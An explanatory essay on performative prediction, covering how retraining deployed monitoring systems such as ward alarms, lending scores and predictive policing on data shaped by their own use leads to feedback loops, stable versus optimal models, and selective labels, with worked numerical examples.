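# Retraining a deployed monitoring system to account for its own effects, and who may do it

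## How a monitoring system changes what it monitors

A monitoring system repeatedly scores or flags cases so that somebody can act on them. Hospitals use such systems to find patients whose condition is getting worse, banks to find fraudulent payments, and school districts to find pupils who may not graduate. Many of these systems use a statistical model fitted to past records. Retraining means fitting the model again, after some months or years, on newer records that have accumulated while it was in use, and then deploying the new version. It is a common remedy when a model's accuracy slips.

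Retraining works well when the model hasn't influenced the events in the new records. A monitoring system often does influence them, because people act on its scores and change what happens next. Machine-learning researchers call predictions that influence outcomes in this way "performative". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs an apology instead of describing one. Research under that name dates from 2020, though economists had worried about the problem since the 1920s.

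### Once round the loop

An alarm system on a general hospital ward might regularly read a patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results and compute a score, such as the probability that her blood pressure will collapse within six hours. When the score passes a threshold, the system alerts a rapid response team, clinicians who come to ward patients whose condition is worsening. The team gives her fluids and a steroid, her blood pressure holds, and she goes home. Her record now shows a high score and no collapse. The next retraining uses that record, along with thousands of others, as an example of what happens to patients with readings like hers.

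This path from score to response to record and back to the model is the feedback loop. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a very similar case in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. They point out that anyone who later compares the scores with the outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk. If the developer then refits the model on those outcomes without allowing for the treatment, patients like her will get lower scores. Some may drop below the threshold, and the team will stop coming to them, although their risk without the team has not changed.

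Developers of real systems have to deal with this problem. Public Health Scotland runs a score called SPARRA, which estimates a person's risk of emergency admission to hospital. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises the complication that, while developers were preparing the fourth version, family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might act on them.

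A monitoring system's first effects are easy to observe on a ward. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared two ward areas of a British district hospital before and after the hospital introduced an automatic system that sent abnormal vital signs to the rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs that open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263, but it is harder to determine how much of that fall the system caused.

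### Own effect and baseline risk

The own effect of a monitoring system is the difference between what happens with the system in use and what would have happened without it. For a bad outcome such as shock:

own effect = P(shock with the system in use) − P(shock without the system)

The baseline risk is the probability of shock without the system. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) defines the causal effect of a clinical model this way.

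Suppose that of 100 patients with a certain set of readings, 30 would go into shock on a ward with no alarm. On a ward with the alarm, it flags all 100, the team treats them, and 10 go into shock. The baseline risk is 30% and the alarm's own effect is minus 20 percentage points, but the record contains only the resulting 10%. Once the alarm runs for every patient, outcomes without it no longer occur, so an estimate of baseline risk has to come from older data, a comparison group or assumptions.

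A prediction is self-negating if it makes its outcome less likely, as here, and self-fulfilling if it makes its outcome more likely. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the self-fulfilling kind with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so their imaginary hospital withholds it from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so he does not get ECMO, and he dies. After five years of such deaths, the retrained model puts the survival of similar patients at 0%. ECMO may have improved a good deal in the meantime, but the data will not show it because none of these patients receives it.

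How people respond to a score determines whether it makes the predicted outcome more or less likely, and the same score can prompt opposite responses on the same ward. *A Real-Time Early Warning System for Monitoring Inpatient Mortality Risk* describes a warning that can bring a rescue team to most patients, but for a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order can prompt staff to talk to the family and begin end-of-life care. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) use a mortality score as their standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction, in which the team responds to a high score by replacing life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies.

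Self-fulfilling effects are the harder of the two to notice because the outcomes agree with the scores. A model can stay accurate after deployment and still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses this case in detail.

### Drift, gaming and plain error

Fybish and Susnjak separate the internal shifts that a deployed model causes from external ones, such as an aging population or new treatments. A simple comparison of old and new data mixes the two. This is the weak point of the study by Subbe and colleagues, which compared an earlier period with a later one, so the fall in deaths reflects both the alarm and everything else that changed between them.

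*Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* covers three periods at one hospital and shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. Deaths fell from 15.1 to 12.9 per 1,000 admissions after the hospital set up a rapid response team, before it had automatic alerts. After it added the alerts, team activations rose from 14.4 to 26.3 per 1,000 admissions, but overall mortality stayed about the same. Someone who compared only the first and last periods might have credited the alerts with the earlier improvement. The study cannot prove that the team caused that improvement either, since that too is a before-and-after comparison. It also shows that staff can respond far more often without a visible change in the outcome.

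*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) models this difficulty mathematically. In its simplest model, the average outcome is a baseline that does not depend on the deployed model, plus the deployed prediction times a multiplier that measures the strength of the feedback. Three successive versions of the retrained model are enough to calculate the multiplier if it and the baseline stay constant, but if either drifts over time, the calculation no longer isolates the feedback without further assumptions.

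Gaming is different because it requires intent. A borrower who learns what raises her score in a bank's model may change how she makes payments. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a patient who knows that "high-risk" people get extra follow-up may exaggerate his symptoms. The system prompts this behaviour, so a full account of the system's effects should include gaming. But a system can also have effects of its own without gaming. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation service recommends the fastest road, drivers take it, and the road jams, though nobody has tried to manipulate anything. The patient on the ward may not know that she has a score, and rules against cheating would not fix the feedback loop she is in.

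Plain error is the hardest of these to distinguish from the system's own effect, because a false alarm and a prevented collapse both appear in the record as a high score followed by no event. Ansari and colleagues measured how much this can distort an evaluation, using a published hospital model and its data. When the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, they added one to the data with a certain probability. If such a patient had suffered the bad outcome, they removed that outcome with another probability, to simulate effective treatment. Although the model did not change, its measured ability to rank patients by risk fell significantly as the two probabilities approached one.

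A further simulation raised the probability of intervention by 0.16. The measured share of alerts followed by a bad outcome was then off by about 65% in relative terms, and the measured share of bad outcomes that the model had caught was off by about 40%. The size of the distortion in a real hospital will depend on how often staff follow the alerts and how well the treatments work. But the more harm a model prevents, the worse it looks, so a hospital that takes the figures at face value may "correct" or abandon a system that was saving patients.

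### Two routes into the data

In the cases so far, the response changed what happened to somebody. A response can also determine whether anybody records the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak list these as separate kinds of loop, and lending has examples of both. A bank that charges a risky applicant more interest makes her more likely to default, so the score has changed the outcome. A bank that rejects the applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, so the next training set contains only people the old model approved.

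On a ward, a score can change both what is recorded about a patient and what happens to them. Suppose a nurse takes extra blood samples from a flagged patient and finds a kidney injury that would have gone unnoticed in an unflagged one. At this point, the score has affected only whether the injury was recorded. If the team then treats it, the score has also changed the outcome.

The two cases need different repairs. If the response determined what got recorded, it may still be possible to collect the missing facts, for instance by testing some unflagged patients. But when treatment prevented the shock, there is no missing fact to collect, and one can only infer how probable the shock would have been without treatment.

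### Can a public forecast be right?

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is an invented bank in 1932 that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money, which makes it fail. The depositors can then cite the failure as proof that they were right, which is why Merton wrote of "a reign of error". He noted that predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not influence its orbit. A footnote covers the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" that prevents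 its own fulfilment. Merton's definition is narrower than current usage because he required the belief to be false at the start. The 9% in the ECMO example might not meet it, since it may have been a fair estimate when the model went into use, but acting on it still produced deaths that treatment could have prevented.

Formal replies to Morgenstern came in 1954 from Herbert Simon and from Grunberg and Modigliani. They asked whether a forecast can still come true after people have heard it and reacted. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or towards the underdog.

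Even when people react to a published forecast, there is at least one forecast that will prove correct, provided the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. A graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the published forecast and the vertical axis is the outcome that follows, both from 0% to 100%, and the two are equal along the diagonal. When the forecast is 0%, the outcome cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. When the forecast is 100%, the outcome cannot be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. A curve with no jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct with people's reactions included.

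On the imaginary ward, suppose that staff put in more effort the higher the score. If the score is 0%, they do nothing extra and 30% of the patients go into shock. If it is 100%, they do everything they can and 10% go into shock. Between those scores, the share of patients who go into shock falls in a straight line. The only score that matches its own outcome is 25%, because 25% of the patients go into shock when that score is published.

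The proof shows that such a number exists, but that isn't enough to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. The proof also assumes that the curve has no jumps. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the theorem rarely applies because smooth reactions are so unlike social life. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data.

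A ward alarm can easily have a jump in its curve, because it has a threshold. Suppose the team comes only for scores of 20% or more, and that 10% of patients go into shock when it comes and 30% when it doesn't. Then no score matches the rate of shock that follows it.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around the jump by letting the forecaster randomise. If half of these patients, chosen at random, get a score of 20% and the other half get a score just below it, on average 20% of them go into shock, matching the scores. Perdomo proves that methods of this kind can always produce well-calibrated predictions, meaning they match the outcomes on average across a chosen set of tests, however abruptly people react. In many cases the computation is no harder than ordinary model fitting.

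He also shows that the result may be worthless. If outcomes simply follow the forecast, half the cases go badly when everyone's score is 50%, and none do when everyone's score is 0%. A score of 50% for everyone is then perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help tell one case from another, and it causes harm that a score of 0% would have avoided.

### What to predict, and who decides

Morgenstern's doubt has an answer, but being right after publication is a weak requirement for a monitoring system. On the ward with the smooth response, one patient has at least three defensible risk figures. Her baseline risk is 30%, the forecast that comes true once staff have seen it is 25%, and her risk if the team does everything it can is 10%. A nurse deciding whom to see first needs the 30%, ideally with the 10% beside it, because the difference is how much a visit can lower the risk. A manager counting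 intensive-care beds for tonight needs the 25%, because bed use depends on how many shocks actually occur. More data would make each estimate more precise but would not determine which one the screen should display. Perdomo similarly writes that part of the answer lies in rethinking what the goals of prediction should be.

Someone makes that choice at every retraining, even if only by picking which column of the record counts as the outcome. The decision could fall to an engineer at the company that sells the alarm, the hospital that bought it, the clinicians responsible for the patient, or a regulator. Knowing how to estimate baseline risk does not give the engineer the authority to change a score that a ward relies on. A hospital entitled to request the change may not have access to the code.

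## What ordinary retraining settles on

When a developer repeatedly retrains a model, each version influences the records from which the next one learns. After enough rounds the versions may stop changing. This can happen because the model fits the outcomes that its own use produces, so it does not show that the model is right.

### Stable and optimal models

Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, working with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, put repeated retraining into mathematical form in 2020. They write θ for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights on pulse and blood pressure, and D(θ) for the data that arise while model θ is in use, with everyone's reactions included. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a record z. A common choice is the squared difference between the score and the outcome. If θₜ is the version now in use, retraining produces

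θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θₜ)

Here E is the average, and "argmin" means the θ that makes that average smallest. The next version is the model that best fits the data the current version generates.

A stable model is one that retraining returns unchanged:

θ(stable) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ(stable))

The optimal model has the lowest loss once its own effect on the data counts too:

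θ(optimal) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ)

The two formulas differ only in where the data come from. A stable model has to score better than the alternatives on one set of data, which its own use produced. In the search for the optimal model, each candidate is scored on the data that its own use would produce, so it can score well by changing the outcomes as well as by predicting them.

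### One group of patients, retrained again and again

Consider some ward patients who are sicker than those in the earlier examples, with a baseline risk of shock of 0.5. Staff respond in proportion to the score, and treatment lowers the risk by 0.8 times the score:

share who go into shock = 0.5 − 0.8 × score

If all these patients get the same score and the developer uses squared loss, the best-fitting score is the share of them who went into shock in the latest records. The first version is trained on records that predate the system, so it correctly scores these patients at 0.5. Staff respond vigorously, and the share who go into shock falls to 0.1. The second version scores them at 0.1, staff ease off, and the share rises to 0.42. The table follows this group through five versions and also shows what happens if treatment works a little better and lowers the risk by the full score.

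| Version | Score (factor 0.8) | Share in shock | Score (factor 1) | Share in shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.164 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.164 | 0.369 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.369 | 0.205 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Later | towards 0.278 | towards 0.278 | alternates for ever | alternates for ever |

With a factor of 0.8, the scores converge to 0.278, the only score that retraining leaves unchanged, so the model that gives this score is the stable model. With a factor of 1, the stable score is 0.25, but retraining never reaches it from a starting score of 0.5.

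The optimal score for the first case is 0.346. It overstates the risk, since only 0.223 of the patients go into shock when staff see that score. Its squared loss is still lower than the stable score's, 0.188 against 0.201, because the higher score leads to more treatment, which makes shock rarer and therefore easier to predict. Lowering the loss by changing the outcome is steering, which has its own dangers.

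The original score of 0.5 prevents more shock than either of these scores, with only one patient in ten going into shock, yet its squared loss is higher, at 0.25. The loss rises and falls from version to version, but a developer who compared only the first version with the last would see it fall from 0.25 to 0.20, while the share of patients going into shock rose from 10% to 28%. A hospital might have reasons to give these patients less treatment, since treatment takes staff time, but nobody on this ward decided to do that.

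With a self-fulfilling prediction, the stable score differs from the optimal one in the other direction. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin that lands heads more often the more strongly the model predicts heads. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6 without the model's influence, and the model's influence adds one fifth of the amount by which its prediction exceeds 0.5. The stable prediction is then 0.625 and the optimal one is 0.667.

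### When the versions stop changing

Whether retraining converges depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The curvature, γ, is how sharply the loss rises, at the least, on either side of its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved that each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If

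ε < γ/β

that multiplier is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. In words, people's reactions must be weak and smooth enough, compared with how firmly the loss pins down the best fit, for each correction to be smaller than the last.

For squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the ward with a factor of 0.8 has a multiplier of 0.8. Each retraining therefore shrinks the gap between the score and its final value, 0.278, by a fifth. The score first comes within one percentage point of that value at the fourteenth retraining. A hospital that retrains once a year would need fourteen years to get that close, and its patients and treatments would have changed long before then.

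Retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the loss is a straight line, with no curvature, and retraining alternates forever between the two extreme models, however weak the feedback is.

The same paper proves that, when the loss has enough curvature and the data shift gradually, every stable model lies within a bounded distance of every optimal one. This is reassuring when the system's effects are weak, but it helps little on the ward, where the bound allows a gap of up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual gap is about 0.07, though a developer could not have learned that from the theorem.

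Thresholds violate the condition. On the earlier ward where the team comes only for scores of 20% or more, raising the score from 19.9% to 20.1% cuts the share of patients who go into shock from 30% to 10%. A smaller step across the threshold causes the same drop, so no finite ε can bound the response. Retraining on each new batch of records makes the score alternate between 30% and 10%, because no score is stable.

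Many monitoring systems use a threshold to decide when to act. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They cite data from Wisconsin public schools in which the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff. They remark that earlier convergence proofs had to assume a smooth response, which rules out important uses in medicine and education.

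Slow reactions can also keep retraining from converging. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, consider populations whose response depends on earlier versions as well as the current one, as it might if night staff heard about a new version months after day staff. In one of their examples, the original condition would allow any ε below 1, but retraining converges only if ε is below 1/2. One remedy is to retrain only after people's responses to the current version have settled. When groups catch up at different speeds, this takes about as long as constant retraining and needs fewer new models.

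### A score that predicts its own effect

Liley, Emerson and colleagues call this retraining "naive updating" and analyse it for medical risk scores in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021). In their model, a higher score prompts a larger intervention, which lowers the patient's risk. The curve linking score to outcome therefore slopes downwards, and the two agree at exactly one point. Scores from successive versions land on alternate sides of that point, as they do on the imaginary ward. They converge on it if the outcome responds weakly enough to the score. If the slope at that point is −1 or steeper, they end up alternating between two values unless they start on the point itself.

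These results assume that every version perfectly estimates the outcomes in its period, so more data or a better algorithm would not prevent them.

The alternating score is undesirable because patients with identical readings get close attention under one version and none under the next. The converged score looks better, but Liley and colleagues argue against it too, because its prediction includes the effect of staff responding to it. On the ward, 0.278 is the risk of a patient whose nurses have already reacted to a score of 0.278. A nurse who reads it as the risk if she stays away will underestimate that risk by 22 percentage points. The converged score also doesn't generally achieve what the hospital presumably wants, which is the fewest bad outcomes from a limited amount of staff time.

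The second version's score of 0.1 correctly measured the risk that remained after staff had acted on the first version. The mistake was to remove the first version and use 0.1 in its place. In a part of the paper that did not go through peer review, Liley and colleagues consider what would happen if staff kept the old scores and acted on each in turn, so that every new score measured the remaining risk. In a simplified case, this can bring all patients to about the same risk, whatever that costs, but for some plausible responses the scores become chaotic.

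Naive updating can also distort what a model implies about causes. Liley and colleagues imagine a score that correctly links a drug to emergency admissions. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug. If the developer then fits a new score to each patient's original prescriptions and later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is, and doctors may start to prescribe it again.

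It can even make a better model look worse than the one it replaces. In a simulation by the same team, the first model was crude and gave every patient one of two scores, while the second used logistic regression, which suited the simulated patients much better. Without interventions, the first model's scores differed from the true risk by 0.124 on average and the second's by 0.056. When staff acted on the first model before the team fitted the second, the second model's error was 0.197. A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 would keep the crude model. The team advises comparing both models on data from the same period.

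Naive updating is fine if nobody acts on the score. For example, EuroSCORE II, which predicts risk in heart surgery, can be used just to inform patients of their prospects. Naive updating may also suit someone who cares only that the forecast is accurate after people have reacted to it, such as the manager counting intensive-care beds for tonight, provided that the versions converge. Liley and colleagues concede another advantage, since people tend to trust a score more when it is stable. For other uses they recommend alternatives, including a holdout set.

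### The case for retraining anyway

Hardt is much more optimistic. He points out that most of the older theory treats a model's influence on the data as a small disturbance, when in practice it can be the largest influence. His example is a platform where an item's position on the screen accounts for 90% of a click and its quality for 10%. He argues that retraining will eventually settle on quality rather than entrench whatever the platform happened to show first.

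The argument starts from his simple model of feedback, in which the average outcome is s + b × prediction. Here s is the baseline, which he calls the "stable signal", and b is the strength of the feedback. The developer adds a penalty to the loss, δ times the squared prediction, which pulls all predictions towards zero. This is a common technique called regularisation, and its usual purpose is to stop a model from fitting noise. With the penalty, each retraining gives

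next prediction = (s + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

The predictions converge to s / (1 + δ − b) from any first model, as long as b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The developer chooses the penalty δ, and a large enough δ makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is.

Suppose that two videos would hold viewers for 2 minutes and 1 minute without promotion, and that each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of viewing because the platform promotes what it expects people to watch. The first model ranks them in the wrong order, predicting 1 minute and 2 minutes. Without a penalty, retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 3, the predictions are 0.875 and 1.0 after one retraining, 0.828 and 0.625 after two, and eventually 0.8 and 0.4. The better video is ahead after two retrainings, and the final predictions are in the correct ratio of two to one.

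The proof also covers self-negating feedback, where b is negative. On the ward with a factor of 1, a penalty of 0.5 stops the scores from alternating endlessly. Starting from 0.5, they run 0, 0.333, 0.111, 0.259 and so on, converging to 0.2. This stable score matches neither the baseline risk, which is 0.5, nor the share of patients who go into shock when staff see a score of 0.2, which is 0.3.

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. This holds on the ward when feedback is equal for everyone. With a common factor of 0.8, patients with baseline risks of 0.5 and 0.3 end up with stable scores of 0.278 and 0.167, which keep the order and proportion of the baseline risks.

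A ranking is enough for a platform that has to order videos. It is less useful to a hospital that sends a team whenever the score exceeds 0.3, because neither of these patients would now trigger an alert. The team could instead visit the ten patients with the highest scores on each shift. But the calculation assumes that the response is proportional to the score, and under this rule the tenth patient gets a visit while the eleventh, with nearly the same score, does not.

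### When the ranking flips

Equal feedback is a strong assumption in medicine, since treatment helps some patients far more than others. Imagine one group with a baseline risk of 0.6 whose shock responds well to fluids, so that b is −0.9. Another has a baseline risk of 0.4 and a kind of shock that fluids barely affect, so that b is −0.1. Without a penalty, their stable scores are

0.6 / (1 + 0.9) = 0.316 and 0.4 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.364

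The lower-risk group now ranks above the higher-risk group, even though the team can do least for it. A nurse who works down the list will reach the treatable patients second, because treatment has worked so well on them in the past.

Hardt shows that when effects differ between patients, retraining still converges if the penalty is large enough for the strongest feedback in the population. But each kind of patient then has their own conversion from signal to score, and the scores as a whole need not point in the direction of the signal. His statement about rankings should therefore be limited to cases where the feedback is equal or nearly equal across patients.

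A heavier penalty can restore the correct order. In this example, any δ above 0.5 puts the high-risk group back on top, because a large δ outweighs the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. But with δ = 1 the scores are 0.207 and 0.190, so close that ordinary noise in the data could reverse them again. A developer would also have to know roughly how the feedback differs between patients to tell how large a penalty is enough, and could use that knowledge to correct the scores directly.

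Hardt offers a second method for cases where only the order matters. After every retraining, the developer rescales the model to a fixed size and keeps its direction. He proves that this recovers the direction of the signal under positive feedback of any strength, though more slowly as the feedback grows. The main theorem requires feedback that is equal across cases and not negative, so it suits recommendations better than an alarm meant to prevent what it predicts.

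### Finding a stable model

A developer who accepts a stable model with these limits still has to find one. Plain retraining works while εβ/γ is below 1. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that once the ratio exceeds 1, even slightly, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in an arbitrary game. No efficient method is known for that, and most specialists doubt that one exists. The problem remains hard even with squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. A developer could try to force the ratio below 1 with a heavier penalty, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

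This worst-case result applies to models with many parameters whose effects interact. On the ward, each group's outcome depends only on its own score, and the stable score is the baseline risk divided by one plus the factor. Real systems probably lie between these two cases, since a team busy with one patient is unavailable to another.

One way around the difficulty is to keep the old records, which is close to what many developers already do. The calculations so far assumed that each version learns only from the latest batch. If the developer instead adds each batch to a growing pool, the ward with a factor of 1 stops alternating at once. The second version averages 0.5 and 0 to get 0.25, and using that prediction produces 0.25 again.

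Pooling also reduces the swings in the score on the ward with the 20% threshold. The score starts at 30%, then goes to 20%, 16.7%, 20%, 18% and 20%, and stays close to 20% after that. The team comes when some versions are in use and stays away when others are, and over the long run the versions split about equally between the two. No single version is stable, but together they fit their combined data about as well as any one model could.

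Farina and Perdomo prove that a wide range of retraining methods produce an approximately stable mixture of models. Their theorem applies to "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss gets arbitrarily close, over time, to that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, is one such algorithm. Fitting each version to all past data is another, for losses such as the squared one. If the developer picks at random, with equal chances, among all the versions the algorithm has produced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower loss on the data the mixture generates. This holds however people react to the models, even if a small change in a model makes their behavior jump. Farina and Perdomo suggest that this explains why common training methods tend not to run out of control.

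The drawback is that people have to live through many versions of the system. With squared loss, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of deployments, so making it a hundred times smaller takes about a hundred times as many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the count to about d × log(1/ε) in a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, where d is the number of parameters and ε now stands for the permitted error. Going from an error of 0.01 to 0.0001 then only doubles the count. They also prove that, when high accuracy is required, no method can do much better in the worst case.

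The motivating example is a social media platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a ward score with 20 parameters and a permitted error of 0.01, the formula gives about 90 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A platform might make that many in two or three years, but a hospital that updates once a year would need about 90 years.

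Farina and Perdomo show that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of a suitable mixture gives a single stable model, so the developer does not need the randomness. The ward with a factor of 1 is exactly at this limit, and the average of its two alternating scores, 0.5 and 0, is the stable score of 0.25. Above the limit, the developer may have to keep the mixture, and two patients with the same readings can then get different scores by chance. That may be acceptable for a list of videos, but a clinician would find it hard to explain to a patient. A stable mixture also has the same defect as a stable model, because it fits outcomes that it partly caused.

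### When withholding treatment confirms the forecast

On the imaginary ward, retraining partly corrects for neglect. If staff ignore patients with low scores, more of them go into shock, and the next version gives such patients higher scores. Retraining makes no such correction when a low forecast leads doctors to withhold treatment.

In the intensive-care example from Balcarcel and colleagues, retraining lowered the predicted survival of transplant patients from 9%, just under the 10% cutoff for ECMO, to 0%. The retrained version is stable because none of these patients gets ECMO, none survives, and every later retraining returns 0% again.

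The starting point can strongly affect where retraining settles. Suppose, with invented figures, that ECMO has improved and 30% of these patients would now survive with it and none without it. If the first model had put their chances at 12%, doctors would have offered ECMO, 30% would have survived, and the next version would have settled at 30%. Both 0% and 30% are stable, and a difference of three points in the first estimate determines which one retraining reaches. By squared loss, the optimal model is the one that predicts 0% and under which every patient dies. Its loss is 0, against 0.21 for the other, because an outcome that never varies is perfectly predictable.

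Balcarcel and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that a patient's risk also indicates how much treatment would help. This is sometimes true, as ECMO may well be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant. But other patients who are just as likely to die may still benefit a good deal from it, and a forecast of survival alone does not distinguish between them. The example illustrates how the problem can arise but does not measure how often it occurs in real intensive-care units.

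## When the system decides what gets recorded

Retraining can also go wrong when the system doesn't change the outcomes but determines which ones get recorded. The lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a bank that blocks a card payment never learns whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Police discover some offences only where officers patrol, and a tax office finds errors only in the returns it inspects. A model that determines where to patrol, which returns to inspect or which payments to block therefore also determines what data is available to retrain it.

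### Selective labels

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The selective-labels problem arises when an earlier decision determines whether a label exists. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, and points to verification bias, a similar, older problem in medicine. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they will misjudge how accurate their first test was.

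The usual example is pretrial release, which *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes. A score predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, but the records include that outcome only for defendants whom a judge released. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives another example, a child-maltreatment hotline whose records include outcomes only for the calls its staff decide to pursue.

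*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) puts the problem in symbols. Let Y* be the true outcome, and let Z be 1 if somebody looked and 0 if nobody did. The record then contains

Y = Z × Y*

A zero in the record can mean that nothing happened or that nobody looked. A model that only counts recorded incidents treats the two alike.

A bank has to decide how to record the payments it blocked. If it leaves them out, the next training set will contain few examples of the fraud that the current model catches best, and the next version may let that fraud through. If it records them all as fraud, every block will count as correct, including the mistaken ones. Benefit offices face the same problem. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes a self-learning system that the Dutch tax authorities introduced in 2013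 to find errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims. The system treated nationality as a risk factor, and the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. The paper does not trace how those accusations affected later training, but false accusations left on file as fraud would mislead any model trained on them.

### Two districts with the same crime rate

Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, and a patrol in either has a 10% chance of finding an offence. Past records contain 60 offences from North and 40 from South, perhaps because officers used to spend more time in North. The police have 100 patrols a day.

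If they send patrols in proportion to the records, 60 go to North and find 6 offences on average, and 40 go to South and find 4. The records now stand at 66 and 44, which is still a 60 to 40 split, and the expected split stays the same every day after that. Differences in crime don't explain the imbalance, yet each day's findings appear to confirm it.

If every patrol always goes to the district with more records, North gains 10 recorded offences a day and South gains none. After 100 days, North has 1,060 records and South has 40. Fybish and Susnjak note that in extreme cases of such sampling loops, a population can disappear from the training data completely. South has nearly disappeared from these records, and because no patrol goes there, no new finding can correct the error.

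Under the proportional rule, the police can repair the data by dividing each finding by the chance that a patrol would have gone to that district. An offence found in North counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and one found in South as 1/0.4, or 2.5. The day's 6 and 4 findings then become 10 and 10. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. It works because an offence that a patrol would find with chance p adds, on average,

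p × (1/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = 1

so each offence counts equally, however often anyone looks there. (In the example, every patrol also has the same 10% chance of finding something, which cancels out of the comparison.)

| Day | North's share, proportional patrols | North's share, all patrols to the higher district | North's share, proportional patrols with weighted findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
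| 1 | 60% | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% | 53% |
| 100 | 60% | 96% | 50.5% |

The weighted share reaches 50% slowly only because the old, unweighted records stay in the pool. A developer who trained on the new weighted findings alone would expect an even split from the first day.

### Drug records in Oakland

In the best-known study of this loop, *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of actual drug use. There is no complete list of drug offences, so they estimated use by combining a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

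Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, on the city's drug records. The algorithm comes from earthquake science and treats each recorded crime as temporarily raising the risk of another nearby. For every day of 2011, they noted which squares the algorithm would have flagged for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal. They wrote that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

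Those results show that the model copies an imbalance. To test whether it would also amplify one, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and fed the additions back in. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

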